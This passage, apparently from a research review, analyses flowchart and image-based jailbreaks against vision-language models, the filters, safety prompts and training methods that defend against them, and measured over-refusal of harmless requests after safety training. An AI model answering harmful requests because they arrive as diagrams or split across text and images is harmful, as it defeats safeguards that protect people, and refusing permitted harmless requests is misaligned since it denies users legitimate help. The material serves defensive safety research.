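The averages may also make the filters look less effective than they were, because each request had three drawings and a filter had to block every working one to prevent a success. Llama Guard prevented about 12 per cent of the successes (6.9 out of 58.6). Suppose all three drawings of a request worked, and the filter blocked each one with probability b, independently of the others. Then

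b³ = 0.118, so b ≈ 0.49

Llama Guard could have blocked nearly half of the working flowcharts, but it blocked only about 12 per cent if it treated every drawing of the same request alike.

The other two defences add a typed safety instruction to the request. AdaShield-S uses a fixed instruction, and AdaShield-A has another model adapt it. Both worked far better than the filters, with average attack success rates of 6.9 per cent for AdaShield-S and 1.7 per cent for AdaShield-A. The table also gives scores on MM-Vet, a benchmark of harmless image tasks.

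| Model | Attack success, no defence | Fixed instruction | Adapted instruction | MM-Vet, no defence | Fixed instruction | Adapted instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 94 | 12 | 4 | 64.2 | 58.2 | 59.9 |
| Llava-Next | 92 | 22 | 0 | 38.8 | 37.0 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2-VL | 90 | 10 | 6 | 55.0 | 44.9 | 49.8 |
| InternVL-2.5 | 90 | 4 | 2 | 53.1 | 31.9 | 36.7 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0 | 0 | 71.0 | 64.7 | 64.6 |
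| GPT-4o mini | 10 | 0 | 0 | 58.0 | 45.1 | 49.0 |
| Claude 3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 64.8 | 62.8 | 63.2 |

On average, the fixed instruction lowered MM-Vet scores by 8.6 points and the adapted one by 6.4. InternVL-2.5 lost the most. With the adapted instruction, its score for questions that need outside knowledge fell from 42.6 to 19.3, while its maths score fell only from 45.4 to 41.9. MM-Vet rates the quality of answers, so the losses could come from refusals or from more guarded answers.

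### What the instruction shows about the cause

Almost all the flowchart attacks failed once the safety instruction was added, although the drawings and the models' weights stayed the same. The models must have been able to recognise the harm in the flowcharts, unless the instruction made them refuse all flowcharts. Llava-Next did not start refusing images in general, because its MM-Vet score fell by only 2.1 points while the attack success rate fell from 92 per cent to 0. However, *FC-Attack* did not test harmless flowcharts on risky-sounding topics, which would be the best check.

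If the models had never learned to connect this format with refusal, a typed instruction should have had little effect. The evidence still fits a weaker version of the unfamiliar-format explanation, that models can recognise harm in a flowchart but don't check for it unless something prompts them to.

Framing could explain the results at least as well as the drawings could. The flowcharts came with text urging the models to answer, and the safety instruction counteracted it. Under Wei and colleagues' account of competing objectives, we would expect the same results even if the drawings had no effect. The instruction could also have made the models more likely to refuse any request, as some system prompts did in Gupta and Tanwisuth's tests.

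The result gives little support to the idea that diagrams weaken safety training by making steps easier to reconstruct. The steps were just as easy to recover with the instruction as without it, so clear structure is not enough to produce a harmful answer. It could still contribute when no instruction counteracts it.

An instruction does not always work this well on images. The safety reminder in *Safe in Its Own Words* told LLaVA-CoT outright to refuse. It lowered the success rate from 70.1 to 51.5 per cent for requests in images and from 55.6 to 0 per cent for typed ones, which widened the gap between images and text. The comparison is imperfect, because the model did not use its multimodal reasoning mode when there was no image.

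### Safety data for charts

A more lasting remedy is to include harmful requests with diagrams in safety training. In *ChartNet*, Kondic, Li and colleagues (2026) released a dataset of 1.5 million charts with a safety section of 7,000 training and 600 test examples. The examples cover 18 categories of harm, and the chart types named in the paper are bar, line, pie and scatter. Each example pairs a chart and a harmful question with one safe and one unsafe answer, so developers can train a model to prefer the safe one.

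The dataset does not yet provide evidence about refusal. Kondic and colleagues trained models to read charts and answer questions about them, but reported no results from training on the dataset's safety section.

The examples also differ from harmful flowcharts because the harmful request is in the typed question, while the chart shows data on a related sensitive topic. In the published example, someone asks how to get at another person's private data, and the chart shows privacy violations by region. The safe answer describes the chart and gives advice on protecting data. A model trained on such pairs would be trained to decline typed questions when a chart is present, which might help if the mere presence of an image weakens safety training. It would get little training in finding a harmful procedure inside a drawing.

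### Training models to rank instructions

In *Seeing Through Conflicts*, Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar (2026) trained models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which a developer's system prompt outranks the user's request. Their 7,192 training examples contain no safety data. The system prompt sets a simple rule, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, and in half of the examples the user's request conflicts with that rule. During reinforcement learning, an automatic check rewards the model for following the system prompt when the two conflict and the user's request when they don't.

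One version of the data had typed requests, one had the same requests shown as images, and one had an equal mix. In testing, the system prompt contained safety rules, including an instruction to treat text in an image as part of the user's request. The table gives attack success rates (%) against Qwen3-VL-4B for requests shown entirely as an image and requests divided between text and image.

| Version | Request in an image | Request divided |
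|---|---|---|
| Original model, no safety rules | 28.0 | 29.0 |
| Safety rules only | 13.8 | 27.0 |
| Rules and text training | 9.8 | 11.2 |
| Rules and image training | 8.5 | 7.4 |
| Rules and mixed training | 0.0 | 5.4 |

On divided requests, training on text alone produced almost three quarters of the improvement that training on both text and images did. Much of the weakness therefore came from how the model ranked instructions, whatever their format. Adding images to the training data produced a smaller gain.

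Another comparison supports unfamiliarity as the explanation, at least for simple cases. Sansoterra and colleagues trained a version only on images whose instructions did not conflict with the system prompt. Its success rate on requests in an image also fell to 0, so practice with the format, plus the safety rules, was enough for these requests. On divided requests the rate stayed at 22.6 per cent, which suggests that the model needs practice with conflicts too to handle them. But the version trained on both conflicting and non-conflicting images did worse on the simple requests, at 8.5 per cent. Differences of that size may partly reflect chance variation between training runs.

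Training can also make a model better at reading harmful requests. On a harder set, in which the model first had to decode the text in the picture, the larger Qwen3-VL-8B failed to decode 22.8 per cent of requests with safety rules alone and 4.8 per cent after mixed training. Attacks succeeded on about 8 per cent of all requests before the training and 15 per cent after it. Better reading explains only part of this increase, because the success rate among decoded requests also rose, from 10.6 to 15.3 per cent. Wei and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4.

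The effect of mixed training on harmless requests depended on the test. With real pictures, the 8B model completed 97.5 per cent of harmless requests with safety rules alone and 99.0 per cent after mixed training. On harmless typed requests that resemble attacks, completion fell from 91.2 per cent to 87.2 per cent after mixed training and to 77.6 per cent after text-only training. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 81.5 to 79.1 per cent with mixed training.

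None of the training or test sets consisted of flowcharts. The training images were plain black text, and Sansoterra and colleagues note that these images don't represent the variety of instructions in real images. Their judge agreed with human labels 80 per cent of the time, and they counted only fully compliant answers as successes, so these rates exclude partly harmful answers.

### Training on a model's own reasoning

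Other methods do train directly on harmful requests, usually by having a model imitate safe reasoning written by a stronger one. *Safe in Its Own Words* found that this makes models refuse many harmless requests, and proposed generating the examples with the model itself. For each harmful request, the model:

1. writes its initial reasoning, with a short safety reminder;
2. revises that reasoning with guidance on identifying the harm;
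3. writes a final answer, with separate guidance on the decision.

The model then undergoes ordinary fine-tuning on the revised reasoning and final answers. For harmless requests, it trains on its own unguided answers. The table compares this method with three earlier ones on two reasoning models. It shows harmful answers as a percentage of harmful requests, and refusals as a percentage of harmless requests that contain sensitive words or images.

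| Training | LLaVA-CoT, harmful answers | LLaVA-CoT, harmless refused | R1-OneVision, harmful answers | R1-OneVision, harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 30.7 | 60.3 | 33.4 |
| VLGuard | 0.5 | 93.2 | 0.2 | 85.2 |
| MSR-Align | 11.7 | 59.6 | 6.1 | 62.0 |
| Think-in-Safety | 2.8 | 71.7 | 1.3 | 69.5 |
| Self-guided | 1.7 | 55.9 | 2.6 | 58.7 |

Self-guided training has the lowest over-refusal of the four methods, but it still raised both models' refusal rates on harmless requests by about 25 percentage points. If every answer that was not harmful counts as a refusal, the formulas for separation and threshold show that LLaVA-CoT's separation rose from 0.3 to 2.0 with self-guided training and to 1.3 with Think-in-Safety. Its threshold fell by about 1.5 with self-guided training and 1.6 with Think-in-Safety. Both methods made the model refuse much more readily, and the self-guided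 version was better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. These values are only a rough guide because the harmful and harmless requests come from different benchmarks.

Standard tests of ability missed most of this increase in refusals of harmless requests. After safety training with Think-in-Safety, LLaVA-CoT refused more than twice as many harmless requests, but its average score on five harmless image benchmarks fell only from 61.5 to 61.1. The MM-Vet scores in *FC-Attack* may similarly understate how often its safety instructions would block harmless flowcharts about sensitive subjects.

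A test of the separate steps suggests that recognising harm is not enough to make a model refuse. With the reminder and the guidance on reasoning, but no guidance on the decision, LLaVA-CoT still gave harmful answers to 29.9 per cent of requests after training. Adding guidance on the decision reduced this to 1.7 per cent. Sansoterra and colleagues also found cases where a model identified a conflict with its safety rules in its reasoning but still gave a harmful answer. Both results fit the view that models often fail when deciding whether to answer, and neither result depends on the layout of the request.

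The safety benchmarks in *Safe in Its Own Words* include harmful text in images and other image attacks, but no set of flowcharts. It is therefore unknown whether this training would make harmful diagrams succeed less often, or how many harmless diagrams it would make a model refuse.

### What Anthropic publishes about images

Developers could provide more current evidence by reporting refusals separately for text, photographs and diagrams. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 groups its main harmlessness tests by kind of request and length of conversation. It also has headings for child safety, mental health, and bias and integrity, but none for image inputs or diagrams, although the broader safety tests may include images. It lists its multimodal tests, including one called Chartography, under capabilities.

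Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 does not break down its summary of harmlessness results by type of input. The model rarely refused harmless requests, and it answered single harmful requests harmlessly slightly less often than Claude Opus 5 did. These overall rates could be high even if the model handled diagrams badly, as long as diagrams made up a small part of the test.

Separate figures would become more useful as models improve at reading images. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists vision among the newer models' improvements, so fewer harmful flowcharts should fail only because the model misread them.
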